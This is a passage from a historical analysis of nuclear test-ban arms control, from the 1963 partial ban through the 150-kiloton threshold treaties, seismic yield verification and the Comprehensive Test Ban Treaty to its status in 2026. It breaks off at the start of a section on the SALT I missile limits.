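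Khrushchev had less room to compromise than his control of the Soviet government suggested. According to the National Academies, he told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit with his colleagues by offering three inspections. Wiesner recalled that Khrushchev later told an American reporter he regretted the failure to reach a full ban. Asked why he had not gone further, Khrushchev said he did not dare return to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, because its members would have said that Kennedy was playing him for a fool. Wiesner's account is second-hand, but it matches what Khrushchev told visitors at the time.

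Wiesner offers the best evidence on the other side. He thought both governments should have settled on five inspections, since most of the officials he knew never expected anyone to carry one out. The inspections were mainly meant to stop American opponents from claiming that Soviet scientists were cheating undetected. Wiesner also recalled that Kennedy toured the country after the agreement, planning to talk about the environment. When audiences showed little interest, Kennedy switched to the treaty and his hope for a full ban, and their enthusiasm astonished him. Wiesner said Kennedy would probably have fought harder for a comprehensive ban if he had known how much support there was.

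This was a committed supporter's memory, more than twenty years later, of how Kennedy might have acted. Kennedy's audiences were also cheering an existing treaty that let the United States keep testing. Greater public support might have persuaded him to offer five inspections in the winter of 1962–63, when Khrushchev was still offering two or three, but it would not have removed the Chiefs' objections or given Khrushchev more freedom to act. A full ban in 1963 was possible but unlikely.

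Holding out for a few more years might have had a better chance, if Richards and Zavales are right that seismologists met Washington's 1963 verification standard by the late 1960s. But by then few Americans were asking for a full ban. Washington would have found a campaign as strong as the one in 1962 much harder to refuse in 1968.

Governments would have had to refuse the partial treaty to keep up public pressure for a full ban, and that might have meant several more years of atmospheric testing. Even if they had refused it, they could have calmed the public by suspending atmospheric tests without a treaty, as Kennedy did in June 1963. The Vietnam War would have drawn activists away in any case. If people mainly wanted to be rid of fallout, their support for a full ban was likely to weaken as soon as governments found an easier way to end it.

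Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission in 1963, described the treaty in his 1981 book *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban* as a major step towards stabilising the arms race, slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing fallout. But he ended with a plea for a comprehensive ban and a warning that "the hour is late". He also wrote, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, that Kennedy's acceptance of the safeguards may have won over the Joint Chiefs, but "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

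### Détente and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Defenders of the 1963 treaty argue that it created momentum beyond the test ban. Wittner calls it a turning point that reduced Cold War hostility, helped bring about détente and showed that nuclear arms control was feasible. He lists the agreements that followed, starting with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate an end to the arms race. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* adds that the test ban established a global norm against atmospheric testing.

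Some direct evidence links the 1963 treaty to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the Kremlin meeting on 15 July 1963, Harriman reminded Khrushchev that Kennedy expected a test ban to help the nuclear powers deal with the spread of nuclear arms. Harriman hoped to discuss a separate agreement on that once they had settled the test ban, and Khrushchev said he was ready to. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the small American agency that drafted the partial treaty, took on the Non-Proliferation Treaty as its next major project. Success in 1963 gave its staff experience and credibility, and gave both governments reason to think an agreement could survive ratification.

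But the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons began before the test ban. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was already pursuing a declaration in which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union would promise not to pass on nuclear materials or technology. Goodby traces the 1968 treaty to that effort. If anything, the test ban delayed the effort a little at first. Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister in March 1963 that he disliked "tying one difficult problem to another", and until April he gave the test ban priority.

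Both superpowers also had their own reasons to want a non-proliferation treaty. Washington feared a Chinese bomb, and Moscow feared a West German one. According to Burr and Montford, Rusk told the Soviet ambassador in August 1962, a year before the partial treaty, that both countries would be better off if no other state acquired nuclear weapons. China's first test in 1964 made the danger more obvious.

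The 1963 treaty therefore probably made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to negotiate, but little evidence shows that it was necessary. Many other factors could have contributed in the five years between the two treaties, and the superpowers' shared interest in keeping other states from getting the bomb might well have led to an agreement anyway.

The link between the two treaties' texts is much firmer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats the 1963 promise to seek an end to all nuclear tests, and the National Academies describe how governments without nuclear weapons used that promise. Most of them saw underground testing as a symbol of unequal treatment, because they had given up nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers went on improving theirs. At the treaty's review conferences in 1975 and 1980, several of the most important of these governments strongly criticised Washington and Moscow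 for failing to make progress on a full ban. Many considered the failure a breach of the nuclear powers' duty to negotiate in good faith.

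## The 1974 and 1976 limits on the size of underground tests

The United States and the Soviet Union had already signed a second partial agreement when governments without nuclear weapons complained at the 1975 review conference. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 3 July 1974, the two countries agreed not to test any weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to peaceful explosions. Supporters hoped the two countries would lower the limit in stages to zero, but the governments never lowered it.

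### Why 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, needed something to sign at their 1974 summit. According to the National Academies, a planned treaty on long-range missiles would not be ready, and the Watergate scandal gave Nixon another reason to show he was running an active foreign policy. The two sides could quickly agree on a generous limit on underground tests, which avoided the old dispute over on-site inspections and the military's opposition to a full ban.

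Nixon's own staff thought little of the idea. In *Nuclear Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, a memorandum from the National Security Council staff to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Lodal called it "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance". In a second memorandum, *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, Lodal and Sonnefeldt wrote that a limit equivalent to about 140 kilotons in hard rock would be "an international laughing matter" unless the parties also committed themselves to lowering it.

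The United States could already verify a much lower limit. Lodal was confident that it could verify one set at seismic magnitude 4.5, which corresponds to about 5 kilotons in hard rock or 50 in soft rock. The limit Nixon and Brezhnev chose was therefore three to thirty times higher than verification required.

Accounts differ on how the two sides reached 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993) reports that the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger then raised the figure because the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev 2007) gives another version, which Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate both treaties, heard ten years later from one of Kissinger's former deputies. In that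 version, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister settled on 200, and Nixon then talked Brezhnev down to 150. The first version fits better with *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger 1974), which set the American position at "at least 100 KT" a few weeks before the summit. The limits of seismology did not decide the number in either version.

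The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a yield of about 13 kilotons, so the treaty allowed explosions more than eleven times as large. It would still have banned some recent tests by both countries. Timerbaev counts seven American and 18 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons from 1969 to 1973. Some large underground tests had also leaked radioactive debris across borders, in breach of the 1963 treaty.

But both countries had nearly finished developing their largest warheads. The United States also had few places left to hold big tests, because they damaged buildings in Las Vegas and its alternative site, an Alaskan island, was politically difficult. The Soviet Union had a remote site in the Arctic. The limit therefore removed a possible Soviet advantage while barely restricting the American programme.

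The two governments made the limit even less restrictive by delaying it until spring 1976, which let the laboratories move their large tests earlier instead of giving them up. In June 1974 Nixon ordered a programme to complete "all essential testing" above 100 kilotons by the beginning of 1976. Over the next two years, according to van der Vink and Paine, the United States tested prototypes with yields two to seven times the coming limit. The director of the Livermore laboratory later testified that these tests had provided enough data to certify warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles, and that he assumed Soviet scientists had done the same.

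After 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union could still check large weapon designs with smaller tests, as McNamara had told the Senate in 1963, and more accurate missiles made very large warheads less important. The United States held about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278 between when the limit took effect and its ratification in 1990.

### Peaceful explosions

The 1974 treaty covered only weapon tests. A nuclear device for digging a canal works the same way as a bomb, so a country could have tested large weapons by calling the tests peaceful. Closing this loophole took 18 months of negotiation, compared with about three weeks for the text of the 1974 treaty.

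The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed in May 1976, limited each explosion to 150 kilotons but allowed groups of explosions totalling up to 1.5 megatons. The Soviet Union wanted to use such groups to divert rivers. It carried out its peaceful explosions far from its test sites, in places whose geology foreign seismologists knew poorly. The treaty therefore gave the other side the right to send observers with instruments whenever a group totalled more than 150 kilotons.

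Khrushchev had refused even one inspection in 1963, so the Soviet agreement to admit observers was a real change and is some of the better evidence that partial agreements build momentum. But the observers could attend only explosions that the host had announced, whereas the inspectors in the earlier dispute would have looked for secret ones.

### Turning a tremor into kilotons

Seismologists verifying a full ban need to decide whether an explosion took place, but to verify a limit on yield they also have to measure its size. Lodal and Sonnefeldt warned in 1974 that seismic signals were too unpredictable for verification to go smoothly, and that apparent violations might increase tension between the two countries.

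The measurement has two steps. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude from the P-wave:

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the size of the ground movement, *T* is the time one wave takes to pass, and *C* corrects for distance. They average the results from many stations and then find the yield, *Y*, from a second formula:

*m* = *k* + *s* log *Y* + *g*

American analysts derived the constants *k* and *s* from explosions of known yield in Nevada and from French tests of known yield in the Sahara. The last term, *g*, corrects for differences in geology between those sites and the site under observation.

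Correcting for the geology of the test sites caused most of the trouble. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the U.S. Congress, explains that hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits the waves strongly. A Soviet test therefore produced a magnitude 0.3 to 0.4 units higher than a Nevada test of the same yield. Americans had seen a similar effect in 1965, when the formula for Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

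Lodal and Sonnefeldt equated magnitude 4.5 with 5 kilotons in hard rock and magnitude 5.75 with 140, so a tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.86 units of magnitude. On that scale, an uncorrected difference of 0.35 units multiplies the estimated yield by about 2.5. By this rough calculation, a legal Soviet test at the treaty limit of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 380.

American analysts made a correction, but for years it was too small. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that one was needed but, to be cautious, recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested. If the true difference was 0.35 units and analysts subtracted half of it, a 150-kiloton test would still appear to be about 240 kilotons.

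Even with the right correction, individual measurements scatter. The usual figure for this uncertainty at the time was a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought analysts could reduce this to a factor of about 1.5 by combining different kinds of seismic waves, and to 1.3 if they also calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield.

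To help calibrate yield measurements, the 1974 treaty required each country to give the other geological data and the yields of two explosions for each distinct testing area. This requirement applied only on ratification. Senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, but the data that would have improved the measurements depended on ratification. The exchange did not take place until 1988. An earlier exchange would not have resolved every doubt, because the original treaty gave neither side a way to check that the other had reported its data honestly.

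### The charges of Soviet cheating

Soon after the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. President Carter's administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In January 1984 President Reagan made the dispute public by telling Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely" to have violated the treaty. By early 1985, according to a tally Timerbaev kept, the United States had made 13 inquiries about possible violations and the Soviet Union had made eight.

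The charge that the Soviet Union had tested above the 150-kiloton limit was probably wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, but so did about the same number of American tests when measured the same way. If a country tests close to a limit, some estimates will exceed it even when the tests do not. Scientists at Livermore, a laboratory with a strong interest in continued testing, also found the Soviet pattern consistent with compliance. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the accusations to a failure to account properly for geology.

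The largest tests in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. Those who suspected cheating took this as a sign that Soviet scientists had obeyed the limit at first and then ignored it, but the scientists may just have moved their larger tests there from the Arctic. The Soviet government also later agreed to let Americans calibrate the Kazakh site. A government hiding violations would have had reason to refuse, because calibration would also improve the estimates of its past tests.

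Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Most Soviet land-based missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, they said, so even an occasional test at 300 or more would be useful. But a government planning to cheat cannot control whether a test is measured as too small or too large. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at more than 600. If the errors are independent, the chance that two such tests would both appear legal is one in 1,600. Soviet scientists might have exceeded the limit slightly without being caught, but they could not have hidden a programme of tests at twice the limit.

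### Two predictions

When the treaties were signed, supporters predicted that the parties could lower the limit as their confidence grew, and eventually ban all tests. According to the National Academies, some advocates of a full ban thought that 150 kilotons was so high as to be meaningless, and that a threshold would be hard to remove once it was in a treaty. American military leaders and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a threshold partly because they, like its supporters, thought it could lead to a full ban.

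The 1974 treaty committed the parties to continue negotiating a full ban, but set no dates for lowering the limit. In a 1975 memorandum, Lodal offered Kissinger a choice between studying how to move from the threshold towards a full ban and deciding to "forget CTB for now". Kissinger approved the study. President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1976, but did not want them debated during his election campaign.

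Carter also saw little value in the threshold treaties. He opened talks on a full ban in 1977, and his administration feared that senators would attach conditions to the treaties that made a full ban harder to reach. The talks failed, but the threshold had not prevented three governments from trying to negotiate a full ban.

### Reagan's step-by-step policy

The Reagan administration refused to resume Carter's talks on a full test ban. In 1982 it said that a ban remained a long-term goal but would not help security under present conditions. In December of that year, the United States cast the only vote against a United Nations resolution calling for substantive negotiations. The administration openly wanted more tests to develop new warheads and check old ones. When senators pressed it to ratify the threshold treaties, it replied that their verification provisions had to be improved first.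 The Soviet Union initially refused to renegotiate.

To improve verification, the administration preferred CORRTEX, a method of measuring yield at the test site. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. American officials expected the method to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites for explosions above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that well-calibrated seismology could be about as accurate.

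CORRTEX could not help verify a full ban, since it works only if the testing country announces the explosion and lets foreigners prepare the site. Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have helped verify both a full ban and limits on test size. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up three around the Kazakh test site. When members of Congress proposed 12 official stations the next year, the White House rejected the proposal, even though Moscow seemed willing.

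The two governments tried out on-site measurement in 1988, with one explosion at each country's main test site. In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, slightly over the limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty. That was reasonable given the method's uncertainty, but the same reasoning cleared most of the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations.

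In June 1990 the two countries signed new verification protocols. These allowed each side to send personnel to the other's test site, take rock samples, examine the container holding the device and measure the shock wave close to the explosion. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously in September, and they came into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

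### A route to a full ban or a way of postponing it

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the renegotiation was mainly a delaying strategy. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study that the administration attacked and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. But they quote Frank Gaffney, a test ban opponent who had just left a senior Pentagon post. He wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because the more time negotiators spent on it, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for a full ban. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same.

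Timerbaev, by contrast, argues that the threshold treaties and their protocols brought unprecedented openness about nuclear testing, created favourable conditions for monitoring a full ban, and supplied elements that negotiators reused in the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Soviet and American officials had worked at each other's most secret sites, which neither government would have allowed in 1963. The treaties could therefore have left useful habits and procedures even if they were a delaying tactic.

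A gradual approach could also have been designed to reach a full ban. Under one that the Office of Technology Assessment outlined in 1988, the parties would first ban tests above 10 kilotons, a limit that existing methods could verify with confidence, and build a monitoring network intended to work down to 1 or 2 kilotons. Operating the network would show how well it performed, and the parties would lower the limit accordingly in periodic reviews. The 1974 treaty set a limit fifteen times as high and had no procedure for lowering it. Most of the later work on verification concerned large explosions that nobody was trying to hide.

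Under Reagan, the step-by-step policy was a way of postponing a full ban. His administration opposed a full ban for other reasons, and would probably have refused one even without the threshold treaties. The treaties gave it something else to negotiate when Congress demanded progress. This may have added to the delay, but probably by much less than the 14 years it took to ratify them.

President George H. W. Bush's administration continued the policy. When it submitted the treaties in 1990, it said they would have to operate for an unspecified period before it could consider any further limits. But in 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on all American tests without first lowering the threshold.

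## How a comprehensive test ban was reached in 1996

Between 1977 and 1980, American, Soviet and British negotiators wrote a nearly complete draft of a full test ban, which was still unused when Congress halted American tests in 1992. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature less than four years later. The 1963 treaty helped at several points in this process but was rarely decisive.

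### The talks of 1977–1980

President Carter had campaigned for a full ban, and talks with the Soviet Union and Britain opened in Geneva in October 1977. Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the test ban by a former Greenpeace campaigner, describes three early disagreements. The two sides differed over how intrusive verification should be. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep conducting peaceful nuclear explosions, and did not want the treaty to take effect until France and China had joined.

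Disagreement over verification had prevented a comprehensive ban in 1963, but this time the negotiators largely resolved it. The Soviet Union, which had once offered three automatic seismic stations, now accepted ten at named sites on its territory, with encryption to show that nobody had altered the data. The United States and Britain gave up their demand for a fixed number of compulsory inspections a year. Instead, any of the three governments could request an inspection in another's territory after a suspicious tremor, as often as it liked. The other government would either admit inspectors or explain why a visit was unnecessary.

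According to the National Academies, American officials had decided that compulsory inspections were overrated. They reasoned that a government that had just held a secret test would keep inspectors out even if it had signed a treaty allowing them in, and that other governments could treat its refusal as evidence of the test. Officials could have reasoned the same way in 1963, when they were arguing over whether to require three inspections or seven.

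The 1963 treaty does little to explain this change. It included no inspections or shared stations, so neither side gained any practice from it. The 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions, in which Moscow agreed to admit foreign observers, is a more likely influence. Nancy Gallagher, a historian of verification whom Johnson quotes, called the threshold treaties "a dry run" for cooperative verification.

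The negotiators dealt with the other two disagreements by limiting the treaty's duration, reportedly to three years. During that time, the Soviet Union could suspend its peaceful explosions without renouncing them and wait for France and China to join. American officers worried about ageing warheads could hope to resume testing afterwards.

Some problems remained. Britain refused to accept ten seismic stations because its territory was much smaller than the other parties'. The parties had not agreed on how to renew the treaty or on what counted as a nuclear explosion. The definition mattered because laboratories could learn something from experiments equivalent to a few pounds of explosive. None of these problems alone looks serious enough to have prevented a treaty.

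The larger obstacle was opposition in Washington from the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who argued that Soviet scientists could cheat with small explosions and that American scientists needed tests to be sure old weapons still worked. Carter tried to win them over by cutting the proposed length of the treaty from five years to three and agreeing to permit explosions of up to 100 pounds. A committee of the House of Representatives called the result "the worst of both the political and military worlds".

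Carter also needed senior military officers to support SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles, so he put off the hard decisions about testing. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 then stopped the Senate from approving SALT II, and the test-ban talks ended after Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980.

Carter lost little by delaying, because no mass movement was demanding a test ban. The complacency that followed the 1963 treaty probably did the most harm at this point, when the technical disputes were nearly settled and the president wanted a full ban but had a higher priority. Even so, a strong campaign might not have been enough, because the laboratories and many retired officers would have fought the treaty in the Senate.

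### Two decades of seismic trials

Seismologists kept working on verification while the diplomats were deadlocked. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral countries, to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data. The group ran three large trials, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the first, stations exchanged short summaries of each tremor. By the third, they were sending recordings to an experimental data centre near Washington, much as the CTBT's stations now send theirs to Vienna.

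*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the group as evidence that rival countries can test verification together before they agree on a treaty. But it calls the group an imperfect model, because the work took 20 years and relied on arms-control institutions that already existed.

The 1963 treaty unintentionally helped the seismologists by pushing tests underground, which gave them hundreds of explosions to study. But if they could already meet Washington's standard by the late 1960s, as Richards and Zavales judge, they did not need most of the later explosions.

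The work of American and Soviet scientists near Semipalatinsk had a more immediate political effect. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, had suspended Soviet tests on 5 August 1985, the anniversary of the signing of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council then proposed a joint monitoring project with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to show that seismologists could verify a full ban. The Reagan administration opposed the project, although some State Department officials helped it. Gorbachev supported it over resistance from his foreign and defence ministries.

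The scientists ran their experiments for 14 months and compared signals from chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons with those from a small local earthquake. Johnson reports that the results showed nearby stations could detect a one-kiloton nuclear explosion even if a tester muffled it in a cavity, and could tell explosions from earthquakes in similar places. Albert Latter's calculations about cavities had troubled negotiators since 1959. Soviet consent to stations close to the test site was important because such stations partly addressed this problem.

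The project helped Gorbachev win support at home for extending his moratorium, but the United States kept testing. It carried out 14 tests in 1986, while the Soviet Union carried out none. Gorbachev ended the moratorium in February 1987, after the first American test of the year, and the Soviet Union carried out 23 tests that year.

American opponents of a ban began to argue less that it was unverifiable and more that testing was needed to keep old weapons safe and reliable. Solving verification should have brought a full ban much closer if it had been the main obstacle, but the laboratories and the Reagan administration had other objections that better seismology could not answer.

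### The amendment conference of 1991

The 1963 treaty contributed most directly through its amendment rule. In August 1988 Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia proposed an amendment that would turn the treaty into a full ban. Once a third of the parties supported them, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had to call a conference, which met in New York in January 1991.

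The United States could not prevent the meeting, but it and Britain could each veto the result, and both opposed a full ban. The delegates therefore never voted on the amendment itself. They adopted a much weaker decision by 74 votes to 2, with the United States and Britain against and 19 abstentions. A British minister told the House of Lords that the delegates' decision acknowledged "the complexity of the issues" and asked the conference president to consult on resuming work "at an appropriate time" (Hansard, 1991).

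Supporters had used the treaty's own procedure to make two nuclear powers defend their refusal in public. They had also kept a full ban on the diplomatic agenda at a time when nobody was negotiating one. But there is little sign that the conference changed either country's policy. In a United Nations committee debate later that year, Britain repeated that it would have to conduct some underground tests. President George H. W. Bush still opposed a ban in the autumn of 1992.

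### The moratoria

Testing stopped mainly because of events inside the testing countries. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from an underground test at Semipalatinsk, and a large protest movement formed in Kazakhstan. Soviet tests fell from 16 in 1988 to seven in 1989 and one in 1990, in the Arctic. Gorbachev declared a second moratorium in October 1991, two months before the Soviet Union broke up. The Kazakh protests fit the earlier American pattern, in which people campaigned hardest against tests when radioactivity was reaching them.

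President François Mitterrand suspended French testing in spring 1992. On 2 October Bush signed a spending bill that halted American tests for nine months and required the government to seek a full ban by September 1996. His defence secretary and national security adviser had lobbied against the moratorium, and he called the limits on testing "highly objectionable" when he signed. The law also stopped British testing in Nevada.

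Johnson argues that the three moratoria were crucial, and perhaps decisive, in getting governments to negotiate. She disputes the idea that Washington calmly recalculated its interests after the Cold War, pointing out that Congress imposed the American moratorium against the wishes of President Bush and his advisers. She had campaigned for a ban herself and gives campaigners a good deal of credit, but Bush's objections support her account.

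The end of the Cold War probably made the 1992 US testing moratorium possible. During Gorbachev's first moratorium, the House of Representatives tried to cut off money for tests above one kiloton but failed. Congress succeeded in 1992, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and the weapons laboratories had a much weaker case for new warheads. The 1963 treaty was in force both times, so it cannot explain why Congress succeeded only on the second attempt.

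### The bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Negotiations on the CTBT opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. All the Conference's members had to agree on a text, and several nuclear powers were in no hurry to reach one. Britain and France wanted exceptions for small tests to check that weapons were safe.

Governments without nuclear weapons could use the Non-Proliferation Treaty to press the nuclear powers for a full test ban. The treaty's negotiators had been unsure how well it would work, so they had limited it to 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it and for how long. The nuclear powers wanted to make it permanent. The other members agreed that May, and in the accompanying decisions all the members undertook to complete a test ban no later than 1996.

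Hall (2026) writes in *30 years later* that the test-ban talks made serious progress only after this extension. China and France held more tests after the deal, much as American and Soviet laboratories had rushed to carry out their large explosions before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. France held its last test in January 1996 and China in July. But Britain and France gave up their exceptions, and the negotiators agreed to ban nuclear explosions of any size.

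The 1963 treaty deserves some credit for this bargain, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated its promise to end all tests. But governments had cited that promise for 20 years with little effect on the nuclear powers, and they gained real leverage only when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was about to expire and its members could decide its future by majority vote. The 1963 treaty was permanent, so it never needed renewal, and any of its three original parties could block an amendment.

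The American moratorium law had already set a target of September 1996 more than two years before the 1995 conference. The bargain turned that goal into a commitment by all the nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

India, which had first called for an end to testing in 1954, rejected the final text. It objected that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by any date, and that the treaty could not take effect without Indian ratification. Talks in Geneva ended in August 1996 without unanimity, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. President Clinton signed it two weeks later.

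### The monitoring network

The CTBT provides for 321 monitoring stations worldwide, supported by 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 are seismic, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect low-frequency sound in the air and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Half of the 80 are also meant to detect radioactive gases, which can leak from an underground explosion when solid debris does not. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna.

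The Geneva experts of 1958 hoped to identify most explosions of five kilotons or more. The designers of the CTBT network aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere, and the network now works better than the negotiators expected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

The monitoring network was only about 60 percent complete in October 2006, when North Korea conducted a nuclear test of less than a kiloton, but 20 of its stations detected the explosion. Scientists can sometimes detect much smaller explosions where they have good regional records. When a researcher suggested that North Korea had secretly tested in the spring of 2010, scientists at Columbia University examined the seismic data. They concluded that no explosion larger than one ton could have taken place unless it had been muffled, according to the Arms Control Association.

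Very small explosions may still escape detection, or produce a signal that analysts cannot distinguish from a small earthquake or a chemical blast. For such cases the CTBT provides for on-site inspections at short notice. At least 30 of the 51 governments on its executive council would have to approve each inspection. The country under suspicion could not refuse it, whereas under the draft of the late 1970s it could have. But these inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

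### A treaty still not in force

Before the CTBT can take effect, 44 specific states with nuclear technology must ratify it. Soviet negotiators made a milder demand in 1977, when they wanted to wait for France and China. The 1963 treaty needed only three ratifications and entered into force about two months after it was signed, although France and China stayed out. The CTBT's negotiators wanted to bind every state that might test, but this requirement lets any one of the 44 block the treaty.

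The US Senate rejected the CTBT on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against, far short of the two thirds needed. Clinton promised to continue the moratorium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Republican opponents had argued that a ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected. President Obama promised in 2009 to seek approval again, but put his effort into New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, just as a missile agreement had taken priority over a test ban under Carter.

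By September 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

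Governments have nevertheless almost stopped testing. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then declared moratoria. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. But a government can cancel a moratorium at any time. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

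It was not clear what Trump meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests American nuclear weapons, and routinely does so without nuclear explosions. The energy secretary denied any plan to resume explosive tests, and the United States had not resumed them by late September 2026. In late 2025, Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

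Early in 2026 the US government accused China of conducting a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the CTBT, says that data from the treaty's monitoring network and from other civilian seismologists are inconclusive. The five nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree that the CTBT bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, so the ban covers explosions too small to detect reliably from a distance.

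American scientists are trying to narrow that gap. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests. The agency was studying the kind of muffled explosion that Latter described in 1959. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the accusations against China.

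Visits to test sites might settle more questions about compliance than another seismometer could. In 2005, campaigners proposed that the nuclear powers voluntarily show one another that their sites were complying with the ban, but some governments called the idea premature. In October 2026, the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

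As of December 2026, the CTBT has not entered into force. If the United States or Russia resumed testing, the 1963 treaty would still require it to test underground, and the 1974 treaty would limit each weapon test to 150 kilotons. China is not a party to either treaty.

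## Missile limits from SALT I to START

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop adding launchers for long-range missiles. Satellite images showed the number of launchers but not how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. By the end of the 1980s, the Soviet Union had more than four times as many long-range warheads as in 1972. In 1987, the two countries signed a partial agreement on a smaller class of missiles, which put foreign inspectors at missile bases and factory gates. Four years later, they built much of that inspection system into START, the first treaty to limit the number of long-range warheads.

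### What satellites could count

The 1972 Interim Agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. It was meant to last five years while the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty, SALT II. It covered silos for intercontinental missiles and launch tubes on submarines, with ceilings that the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* sets out:

| Country | Land-based silos | Submarine tubes in 1972 | Most tubes allowed | Most modern submarines allowed |
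|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 656 | 710 | 44 |
| Soviet Union | 1,618 | 740 | 950 | 62 |

Each side had to dismantle older launchers to reach the higher submarine limits. The United States could add 54 submarine launch tubes by giving up 54 old land-based missiles.

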